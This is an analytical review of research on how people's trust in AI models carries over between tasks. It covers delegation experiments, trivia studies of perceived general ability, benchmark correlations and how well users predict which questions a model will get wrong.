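Biswas and colleagues judge these results against a slope of zero. They argue that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each new task, because the tasks are unrelated and the AI's accuracy may differ between them. This is close to the principle of choice independence, which holds that a system's performance on one task should not affect whether people use it on an unrelated one. Whether zero is the right standard depends on how correlated the person believes the assistant's abilities are across tasks.

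Let X be the assistant's accuracy on the old task and Y its accuracy on the new one. Before using it, a person expects μ_X and μ_Y. The standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y express how unsure she is of each, and r is the correlation she believes the two accuracies to have. If her expectation of Y rises in a straight line with X, then on learning X she should expect

E(Y | X) = μ_Y + r (σ_Y / σ_X) (X − μ_X)

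She never learns X exactly. She has only her belief at the end of the old task, m, which is her best estimate of X. If the old task's answers tell her about Y only through what they tell her about X, she can put m in its place:

new prior = μ_Y + r (σ_Y / σ_X) (m − μ_X)

The rational slope of her prior for the new task on her final belief about the old one is therefore r σ_Y / σ_X, which equals r if she is equally unsure of both accuracies. Suppose she expected 65% accuracy on both tasks, believes that the two accuracies correlate at 0.3, and finishes the first task expecting 75%. She should begin the second expecting 68%. Three points of the 10-point rise carry over, which matches the main result of the experiment.

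The slope does not depend on the amount of evidence. Someone who has seen only two answers should carry over less in total, but only because two answers have moved m less. The slope does increase with uncertainty about the new task, so if she is twice as unsure of Y as of X, the rational slope doubles to 0.6.

A slope of zero is right only for someone who believes that the assistant's accuracy at travel planning is unrelated to its accuracy with images. Participants had little reason to believe this, since as far as they knew one system produced all the answers. Economists who study customers use the term correlated learning for this kind of inference from one task or product to another. *An Empirical Study of Customer Spillover Learning about Service Quality* (2016) explains that using a brand in one category informs a customer about the brand in another if her prior beliefs about the two,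 or the signals she gets, are correlated.

Results from real language models give some support for a positive r. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an average of 0.56 from an earlier sample of 29 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Some pairs of abilities can be much less closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

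These averages, which make 0.3 look modest, probably overstate the correlation that matters to a user. They come from samples that mix weak and strong models, and much of the correlation arises because strong models do better at everything. A person choosing among the leading assistants sees a narrower range of ability, in which correlations are usually lower. She also needs to know how well most assistants do, because nine right answers out of ten suggest a good assistant only if most would have got fewer.

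Carrying trust over from one task to the next was wrong in this experiment, because higher accuracy on one task meant lower average accuracy on the next. The three accuracies were always 30%, 60% and 90%, so a participant who had just finished the 90% task faced an average of 45% on the next task, and one who had finished the 30% task faced an average of 75%. Someone who knew the design should have used a slope of −0.5 to predict the next task's accuracy from the last one's. Participants did not know the design, so their belief that accuracy would carry over could be reasonable even though it was wrong here.

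Trust carries over too much if it carries over more than people's own beliefs justify, or more than the facts do. The simplest way to learn what their beliefs justify is to ask them. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how much one more right answer would change their belief within a task. They could also have asked how much nine right answers about images would change their expectations for travel. Carryover would be excessive if those expectations later moved further than participants had said they should. Researchers have measured the correlations people expect between trivia subjects, but nobody asked these participants what correlations they expected between tasks. Experimenters could also fix r at zero by telling participants that a separate random draw sets the accuracy in each task. Any positive effect of the first task on expectations for the second would then be a mistake.

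A third test needs no new experiment. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Everyone who did travel last had already seen the AI give three right answers out of ten in grammar and nine out of ten with images, and only the order differed. If those who had just done the image questions expected more of the AI than those who had just done grammar, they were giving the latest task too much weight. The reported slopes do not isolate this comparison because they combine second and third tasks.

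### Experience or optimism

The slope of 0.3 could also arise without any carryover. Some people expect a lot of any AI system, so they will report a high belief at the end of one task and a high prior for the next even if the first task taught them nothing. Consistent with this, participants' priors were 8.4 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation, which they filled in beforehand. Someone who never moves the slider, entering 80 throughout the grammar task and 80 again for travel, also adds to the correlation without having learned anything from the AI's answers. In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues classified 42 of the 240 participants as not updating in any of the three tasks.

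Several regressions in the original paper's appendix help separate the two explanations. Each predicts the prior for a new task, controlling for which task it is and whether it comes second or third. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Regression | Slope on previous final belief | Slope on AI's accuracy in previous task |
|---|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 0.432 (0.045) | not included |
| Pooled, with previous accuracy added | 0.425 (0.046) | 0.018 (0.024) |
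| Random baseline for each person | 0.296 (0.043) | not included |
| Same, with AI literacy and need for cognition | 0.297 (0.040) | not included |
| Random baseline, previous accuracy only | not included | 0.088 (0.023) |
| Each person compared only with themselves | 0.041 (0.050) | not included |

The pooled regression compares optimists with pessimists, so its slope of 0.43 includes the full effect of lasting differences between people. Giving each person a separate baseline removes part of that effect and lowers the slope to 0.30. Adding AI literacy and need for cognition (a taste for effortful thinking) changes nothing, which Biswas and colleagues take as a sign that individual differences do not explain the result. But this regression left out propensity to trust automation, the trait most likely to produce the correlation.

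The last row removes lasting differences between people by comparing each person with herself, testing whether she had a higher prior after the task that left her with the higher belief. The slope drops to 0.04 (95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.14). Taken at face value, this would mean that nearly all of the apparent carryover was personal optimism.

That conclusion would go too far, because with only two observations per person the method underestimates carryover. Suppose someone begins her second task in an unusually hopeful mood. Her prior for that task is high, and because beliefs change slowly, so is her belief at the end of it. By the third task the mood has passed and her prior is back to normal. A high final belief is then followed by a lower prior, which reduces the regression's estimate of carryover.

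The AI's actual accuracy is a better guide, because the tasks came in random order and a participant's optimism could not affect how accurate the AI was. On its own, the AI's accuracy in the previous task had a slope of 0.088. The AI was 60 points more accurate on image questions than on grammar, so people who came from the image questions expected about 5 points more of it in their next task than people who came from grammar. This is the study's best evidence that experience with one task changed expectations of another. The two tasks also differ in other ways, but the AI's accuracy is the most obvious reason for the effect.

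The figures 0.088 and 0.296 are not directly comparable, because the first is a change per point of accuracy and the second a change per point of belief. Converting the first to the second scale requires knowing how much accuracy changed the final beliefs. If an additional 10 points of accuracy raised the final belief by 3 points, the slope on belief would be 0.088 / 0.3, or 0.29. If they raised it by 5 points, the slope would be 0.18. The 0.088 may also be too low for a first change of task. By the third task, participants had seen both other tasks, so previous accuracy reflects only which of them came last, and anyone who remembered both would show a smaller effect.

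When the regression includes both previous accuracy and final belief, the slope for accuracy is 0.018 and not statistically significant. This means that accuracy adds nothing to the prediction of a person's next prior once her belief is known. Biswas and colleagues describe the regression as substituting accuracy for belief, although it contains both, and conclude that subjective impressions shape priors and actual accuracy does not. The regression does not support so strong a contrast, because the AI's accuracy can affect a person's next prior only by changing what she believes, and holding her belief constant removes that effect. Biswas and colleagues come close to this reading when they note that accuracy predicts priors on its own.

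### The effect on delegation

Carryover matters in practice if it changes what people delegate to the AI. Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate. A 10-point increase in believed accuracy was associated with about 20% higher odds of delegating, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54.5%. Among participants with the same belief about the AI, those who were 10 points more confident in their own ability had about 14% lower odds of delegating.

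By these figures, carryover had only a small effect on reliance. The 5-point difference between people who came from image questions and people who came from grammar would raise a 50% chance of delegating to about 52%. The task mattered far more. At the same belief about the AI's accuracy, the odds of delegating were 2.3 times as high for travel as for grammar, and 3.2 times as high for image questions as for grammar. Participants may have found those tasks harder, or found planning an itinerary more tedious than judging a sentence.

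Slow updating makes the small effect last longer. If two people begin a task 5 points apart, each as sure of their starting belief as if they had already seen ten answers, then after ten real answers they would be 2.5 points apart if they updated as Bayesians, and almost 4 points apart if they updated at half that pace.

### An agent that sends email

Participants in the three-task experiment could lose at most part of a bonus if they delegated and the answer was wrong. AI agents can also act on a user's behalf, and the consequences of a mistake then depend on the task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had it find a tuition deadline among mixed documents, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers,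 plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task, in the order done | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Sending an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
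| Checking a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate trust for each task and not for the agent as a whole. Trust ratings did differ somewhat between tasks, but mostly because of the email task. Ratings for the other four tasks varied by only 0.15 points, so the results would also fit a single impression of the agent, with email as the one exception. The study cannot show calibration in the strict sense, because it did not compare trust with the agent's measured success rate.

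The students' distrust of the email task was only partly about accuracy. They rated it the least successful of the five tasks, but all 20 also objected that the agent had sent the message without asking. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused for review. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the students could look at the agent's answer before acting on it, and their trust stayed near its usual level. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that expectations of competence may carry over between tasks, as Biswas and colleagues found, while the wish for control depends on the task.

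The loss of trust did not last. In the internship comparison, the task right after the email, average trust was 3.95, slightly higher than before the email. But all the students did the tasks in the same order, so no group did the comparison without the email first, and trust in the comparison might have been even higher without it.

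## Trivia in four subjects: expecting one general ability

How much trust a person can reasonably carry over between tasks depends on how closely related she believes the system's abilities are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) estimated that belief for four trivia subjects and compared what people expect of an AI with what they expect of another person.

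### Sixteen sets of questions and a partner

The participants were 203 people in the United States who did paid online work through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Every round had one set each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many of the 12 questions they had got right and how many a partner had got right. They could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accurate estimates of the partner's scores.

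The partner was either "an AI system" or a person with a name such as Anna or Felix. Two thirds of the participants saw both actual scores as feedback after each pair of estimates. The rest never saw any scores, so their estimates show what people expected without any evidence.

Kelly and colleagues took the human partners from a pilot study of 34 people, using the five best and the five worst. For each subject, they then looked for a language model about as accurate as each of these groups:

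| Subject | Accurate people | Accurate AI | Inaccurate people | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art history | 75.4% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Video games | 73.8% | 72.9% | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Cities | 71.3% | 70.8% | 33.8% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | 90.0% | 89.6% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

The partners were so closely matched in accuracy that it cannot explain why participants judged AI and people differently. But neither AI partner was a single system. The accurate one used one version of GPT-3 for mathematics, an older version prompted in two different ways for art and video games, and another model, UnifiedQA, for cities. Participants had no way of knowing this, and those who assumed that one system produced all the scores were wrong.

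### Ability minus difficulty

A score of 8 out of 12 could come from a strong candidate on a hard test or a weak candidate on an easy one. Test designers separate the two with item response theory, which gives every candidate an ability, a, and every question or set of questions a difficulty, d, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

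If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, or about 9 right answers in 12, and if it is lower by 1, 27%, or about 3 in 12. Nobody can observe a or d directly. But when many people take the same sets, a set on which most of them do badly is probably hard, and someone who does better than others on the same sets is probably able. A computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

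Kelly and colleagues applied the same calculation to participants' guesses about their partners, treating the guesses as test scores. If someone guesses that the AI got 9, 10, 9 and 11 questions right, the calculation gives the AI's perceived ability. It also gives each set's perceived difficulty for the partner, which may have little to do with its actual difficulty for the partner.

They fitted two versions. In the simpler one, each participant credits the partner with a single ability. This version allows for a general belief that some sets are harder than others, but not for participants who disagree about whether the AI is better at mathematics or art. The second version gives the partner four abilities, one per subject, and estimates the correlation between abilities for each of the six pairs of subjects. If all six correlations are close to 1, the four abilities behave almost like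 one.

An invented example shows why the correlations matter. Suppose that a participant thinks the AI has an ability of 1 in both art and mathematics, and that both sets have a difficulty of 0, so she expects 8.8 right answers in each. The AI then does badly in art, and she lowers her estimate of its ability there by 1.2, to −0.2. If she was equally unsure of both abilities, the formula for rational carryover tells her to lower her estimate for mathematics by 1.2 times the correlation she believes in:

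| Believed correlation | Perceived ability in mathematics | Expected score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 |

The inaccurate AI in the experiment averaged 7.5 out of 12 in mathematics. A participant who assumed a correlation of 0.9 would have overestimated that score at first and underestimated it by the end, without seeing the AI answer any mathematics questions.

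### High expectations and slow learning

Participants without feedback rated the AI an average of 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, but another person only 0.8 points above. Those with feedback adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. For inaccurate partners, the difference was about 0.2 points.

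People did distinguish between subjects, though allowing for this improved the model's predictions only slightly. Kelly and colleagues fitted the single-ability and four-ability versions without each participant's last four sets, then used them to predict the guesses on those sets. Picking one of the 13 possible scores at random would give each a probability of 7.7%. For AI partners, the typical probability given to the score a participant guessed was 16.2% with the single-ability version and 17.9% with the four-ability version. For human partners, it was 16.4% and 17.6%.

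Participants distinguished between subjects, but they saw abilities in different subjects as more strongly correlated for AI partners than for human ones. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias because the AI and human partners had almost the same strengths and weaknesses.

The correlations are weaker evidence for such a bias than they seem, because they describe differences between participants. If some people think highly of AI in every subject and others think poorly of it in every subject, the perceived abilities will be strongly correlated, even if each person sees no connection between knowing about art and knowing about video games. Opinions of AI may vary more than opinions of a stranger called Felix. The same problem arose in the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, where lasting optimism about AI could look like carryover. Separate abilities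 also improved the predictions slightly more for AI than for people, which is odd because a nearly unified ability should have made them less useful.

Changes from one round to the next are better evidence. Participants with the inaccurate AI at first underestimated it in mathematics and video games, so the feedback in those subjects should have raised their estimates. Instead, their estimates fell by similar amounts in all four subjects after the first round. They seem to have let the AI's poor results in art and cities outweigh its better-than-expected results in the other two subjects, as people would if they thought it had a single ability. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other research, where people who saw a system's weaknesses early later underestimated it.

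By the last round, participants' estimates differed between subjects, but by less than the true scores did, especially for AI partners. The estimates stayed close to the partner's overall average. Some of this gap is reasonable, because participants had seen only 36 answers (three sets) in a subject before their last estimate for it. A Bayesian who gave their initial belief the same weight as ten answers would by then have moved 78% of the way from that belief to the partner's observed accuracy. More experience might have closed the gap, but the experiment was too short to tell.

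Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people use themselves as a starting point for judging a partner. For human partners, the best predictions came from assuming that participants started from their own sense of how hard each set was and adjusted for a difference in ability. For AI partners, assuming that participants judged the AI separately from themselves worked slightly better. Without feedback, however, the first assumption worked slightly better for AI too, so people with no evidence may partly judge what is hard for an AI by what is hard for them.

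### How closely the abilities of real models are related

The experiment cannot show whether expecting one general ability is a mistake, because the true correlations in it depend on which partners the researchers chose. They took the best and worst people from the pilot and matched the AI to them. This ensured that the accurate partners beat the inaccurate ones in every subject, which produces positive correlations almost by itself. Each participant also saw only one partner, so she could learn that it was better at mathematics than at art, but not whether partners who are good at art tend to be good at mathematics.

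Tests of many language models can answer that question. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the closest match to the trivia experiment, analyzes multiple-choice exams across 4,272 models and 56 subjects. Correlations between subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. Xie and colleagues also used item response theory to estimate each model's general ability. In most subjects, ranking the models by performance in that subject gave nearly the same order as ranking them by general ability. College mathematics was the main exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.44.

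The models in that analysis were mostly small, and about 98% were variants that members of the public had made from a few original models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used over 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard to compare six possible relationships between results on different benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The one that best described the results combined one general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark.

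Larger and more recent models show a similar pattern, with somewhat lower correlations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. *GIM* (2026) compared recent leading models in seven task categories and found "broad stability rather than sharp per-category specialization".

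By contrast, *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 models in Chinese and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between 22 areas of ability. The models included some specialised for using software tools, which scored 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for general commercial models. Specialised models like these lower the correlations, but they are probably only part of the explanation. The higher correlations reported earlier are a better guide for someone who uses a general-purpose assistant.

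### What a high correlation tells a user

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how much of the correlation between tasks can come from mixing strong and weak models. Across 45 models, the average correlation between 13 tasks was 0.66. With the effect of each model's general ability removed, the average fell to 0.09. The remaining correlation averaged 0.38 between tasks that drew on the same kind of ability and 0.07 between other tasks.

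The higher figure suits someone who, like the participants in the trivia experiment, knows only that her partner is "an AI system". She can use its art score to judge whether it is a good or bad model, and should raise or lower her expectations of it in mathematics accordingly. The lower figure better fits someone who has already picked one of the leading assistants.

Newer models do better than older ones at almost everything, which also raises the correlations between benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models, and 77% after an adjustment for release date. Among models released since September 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was only 0.43. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but that average comes from four models.

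A model's accuracy can differ between subjects even when scores in those subjects are perfectly correlated. If every model scored 40 points lower in art than in mathematics, the correlation between the two subjects would be 1. In the exam data of Xie and colleagues, every marketing question was answered correctly by more than half of the models, whereas most high-school mathematics questions were answered correctly by fewer than half. Yet the models that did best in one subject were usually among the best in the other. The participants in the trivia experiment may therefore have been right that an AI's abilities are correlated, but wrong to keep their estimates so close to its average score.

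A model's accuracy can also vary greatly between two forms of the same task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested ten models on finding tokens hidden in boxes without opening any box needlessly. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it was given the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it was also given a description in words that added no new information. Human participants did about equally well with images and with text, so a user who judged the model by her own experience would not expect this difference.

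Whether strong performance extends to untested tasks depends partly on why abilities correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or developers may train them separately for each of the many things customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case, a good record on common tasks would be a poor guide to an unusual task that no developer had worked on.

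Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second possibility. After general ability, the next strongest pattern in the scores was that Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at long tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This matched what Anthropic was known to be working on. A better test would be whether general ability also predicts results on a very unusual task, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

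## From one answered question to the next

The trivia participants judged their partners on sets of 12 questions, but someone trying out a chatbot often has only one answer to go on when deciding what else to ask it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people infer from one such answer and asked whether these inferences lead them to use strong models for the wrong tasks.

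The rule people use to infer from one answer how a model will do on another question is called the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is a posterior belief, the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

### When users choose the questions

Researchers who run a benchmark put the same questions to every model. Users choose their own questions, and they may ask more of a model they think highly of. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and let h(x | f) be the share of a person's questions to model f that are question x. Human-deployed performance is

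Σ h(x | f) t(x)

or the model's accuracy on the questions that people actually give it. If one model correctly answers everything that another does and more besides, it can never score lower on a benchmark. Its human-deployed performance can be lower, because h may differ between the two models.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but concludes that the second can do all of mathematics. If she has 100 questions of each of the three kinds, she gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. She gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, so its human-deployed performance is 67%.

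The second model gave her twice as many right answers as the first, along with 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps, she does equally well with either model. If it harms her more, she would have been better off with the first.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the stronger one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. They do this by giving the stronger model a question it gets wrong and the weaker model one it gets right. Real users may never choose questions this badly, so the researchers needed data on what people believe.

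### Nineteen thousand judgments

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes. The survey did not name any model.

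The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven of the tasks were subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional exam questions. The other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates did not change. Few people would infer much about a model's arithmetic from its right answer about a television sitcom. As in the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, some participants may also not have bothered to report small changes.

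Random pairs would therefore have wasted most of the survey. Vafa and colleagues ran it in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a language model to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. This gave 18,480 judgments. They then added a test set of 492 pairs, collecting at least eight responses per pair and keeping the majority response, which brought the dataset to 18,972 examples. Because they chose pairs this way, the dataset contains more changes of belief than a random sample would.

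Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, the trained model predicted that beliefs would change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, and the survey responses showed the same pattern. This pattern could arise without a bias against AI, because someone who expects a model to be right 80% of the time learns more from an error than from a success. If her belief is as firm as it would be after seeing eight right answers and two wrong ones, a right answer raises her estimate to 81.8% and a wrong answer lowers it to 72.7%. Participants could easily have ignored an increase of less than two points, and the researchers counted whether beliefs changed, not by how much.

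The difficulty of the task also mattered. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to change people's beliefs about whether the model could answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Similarly, people who saw a robot succeed at an easy task inferred little about whether it could do a hard one. One survey participant's reason was "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", which assumes that what is easy for people should also be easy for a language model.

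### Predicting which answers change beliefs

If people generalized at random, nobody could predict which answers would change their minds. Vafa and colleagues tested this with BERT, a small 2018 language model that they trained further on the survey data. BERT took the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right, and output the probability that a person's belief about the second question would change.

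They measured its success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is also the probability that a random pair of questions that changed beliefs has a higher predicted score than a random pair that did not, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Method of prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
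| The same, plus whether both questions come from one task | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |

The baseline of 0.60 means that wrong first answers were about 20 percentage points more common among pairs that changed beliefs than among pairs that did not. Knowing whether the questions came from the same task accounts for about two fifths of BERT's advantage over this baseline. The rest comes from the text, so people's inferences reflect finer distinctions than exam subject. GPT-4 did much worse than BERT, but it was given only ten examples, while BERT was trained on thousands.

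BERT would probably score lower on ordinary pairs of questions. Vafa and colleagues drew two thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that their selection model ranked most likely to change beliefs, and the remaining third from the 1% it ranked least likely. These extremes are easier to tell apart than random pairs. Even with this selection, only 43% of the test pairs led most respondents to change their belief.

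People may generalize consistently and still be wrong. In a smaller study with high-school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, participants predicted the answers of language models and other people without knowing which was which. They predicted people better, who were more likely than language models to be right when participants were confident of a right answer and to be wrong when participants expected an error. The patterns of human ability seem to fit people's expectations more closely, though only 15 people supplied the human answers.

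### A score for eight models

Vafa and colleagues next asked which language models best match people's expectations. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be a person's belief that it will, after seeing one other answer. Her score for that question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A person scores well if her belief in the model's answer is high when the answer is right or low when it is wrong. α is the weight given to avoiding a wrong answer relative to using a right one. On average, someone with belief b gains b from using the model and α(1 − b) from leaving it alone, so she should use it if b is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% with α = 1 and 99% with α = 99, which might suit medical advice.

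The researchers averaged the score over 500 random pairs of questions for each language model and divided by the highest possible average, so a perfect judge would score 1. They estimated people's beliefs from BERT's predictions instead of using the beliefs of people who had tried these models. Where BERT predicted no change, they left the prior unchanged, and otherwise they moved it towards the average posterior in the survey. BERT's input left out the wording of the model's answer, so a bare answer and a persuasive explanation had the same effect on these estimates.

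| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them. The margins at 99% are very small, with GPT-4 0.002 behind the next model and 0.013 separating all eight. When the researchers repeated the analysis with another scoring rule, GPT-4 was again worst at 99% but still best at 95%.

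### What the score measures when errors are costly

Some algebra shows why the ranking reverses. Let a be a model's accuracy, B the average belief in it on questions it gets right, and D the average doubt, 1 − b, on questions it gets wrong. The normalised score is then

[aB + α(1 − a)D] / [a + α(1 − a)]

Dividing the top and bottom by α gives

[aB/α + (1 − a)D] / [a/α + (1 − a)]

As α grows, the terms divided by α vanish. The share of errors, 1 − a, then cancels, and only D remains. For a very cautious user, the score is therefore people's average doubt on the questions the model gets wrong, regardless of whether it gets 1% or 90% of all questions wrong.

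This penalises good models even when their users are not overconfident. Suppose one assistant is right 95% of the time and its user expects 95% on every question, while another is right 40% of the time and its user expects 40%. Both users are perfectly calibrated, but with α = 99, the first pair scores 0.19 and the second 0.60. The user of the better assistant could improve her score only by learning which questions it gets wrong.

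The published scores are also enough to calculate a, B and D for GPT-4, but the calculation works only if the table's two middle columns, headed 90% and 95%, are really for 95% and 98%, the thresholds in the second analysis. GPT-4's accuracy then works out at about 76%, and the average belief in it at about 63%, both on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong. The estimated beliefs therefore had almost no resolution and were too low on average.

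Alpaca was the weakest of the eight models at the 50% threshold. Rounding makes its calculated accuracy less exact, but it cannot have been much above one half. People's average belief in its wrong answers was 61%. GPT-4 made at most about half as many errors as Alpaca, but it finished last at the 99% threshold because people had slightly more confidence in its wrong answers.

Suppose a person uses each model with a probability equal to her belief in it. Out of 100 questions, she would use about 48 right answers and 15 wrong ones from GPT-4, and fewer than 30 right answers and about 30 or more wrong ones from Alpaca. By the paper's own definition, human-deployed performance would then be about 76% for GPT-4 and no more than about half for Alpaca, so the more capable model would do better.

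A user who insisted on 99% confidence would use a model only where her belief was at least that high. These averages do not show how accurate GPT-4 was in such cases, so the reversal in the calculus example could still occur there. The score cannot show whether it does, because it combines beliefs directly, without identifying which questions such a user would give the model.

Some of the individual mistakes are real. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football puzzle, participants became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong. The model also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not say which of two stories described a clear moral wrong. These models are now several generations old, and people have had more practice with chatbots since the survey. Vafa and colleagues expected the human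 generalization function to change with experience.

### Whether stronger models are easier to predict

Users can more easily choose which questions to ask a model if it makes errors where they expect them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, science questions, geography questions and text-editing tasks, and estimated how difficult people would expect each item to be. All the models made more errors on the items that people would expect to be hard.

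But few tasks had a range of easy questions on which users could stop checking the answers. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4's almost perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more and still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. When earlier models could not solve a problem, they often gave no usable answer. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and people who checked these answers often accepted them.

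Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later gathered dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes do not show how common the failures were. Flawed tests can also make models look less dependable than they are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability? (2025)* reports that bad questions and wrong answer keys caused most of the apparent errors on many simple benchmarks. On one, the average number of errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. Almost every model still made some genuine mistakes.

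Models solve many more problems when they reason at length before answering, but the problems they still miss may be harder to predict from what people find difficult. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, compared models with the hundreds of thousands of students who sit South Korea's university entrance exam. Across 339 mathematics questions, the students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in average model accuracy when models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. Two models with nearly the same accuracy could also fail on different questions, one on those that students found hard and the other on those they found easy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likewise reports that human and model difficulty diverge as models reason more.

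Errors that are harder to predict do less harm when they are rare. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 99.4% of the Korean questions correctly and made only two mistakes. A student who relied on it for the whole exam would have done very well without knowing which kinds of questions it tended to get wrong.

High exam scores may not carry over to longer work. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks (2025)* describes tasks that people find tedious but straightforward. Reasoning models of the time failed at these tasks once they became long enough. A user who had seen one of these models solve a short version would have had little warning that it would fail on a longer one, which only needed more of the same kind of reasoning.

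One right answer from a strong model can still be good evidence about very similar requests. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following (2025)* compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires success across ten closely related prompts. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. Someone who had seen GPT-5 follow one such instruction could therefore expect it to follow all the variants roughly 92% of the time (88/96), but only 48% of the time for Qwen3-32B.

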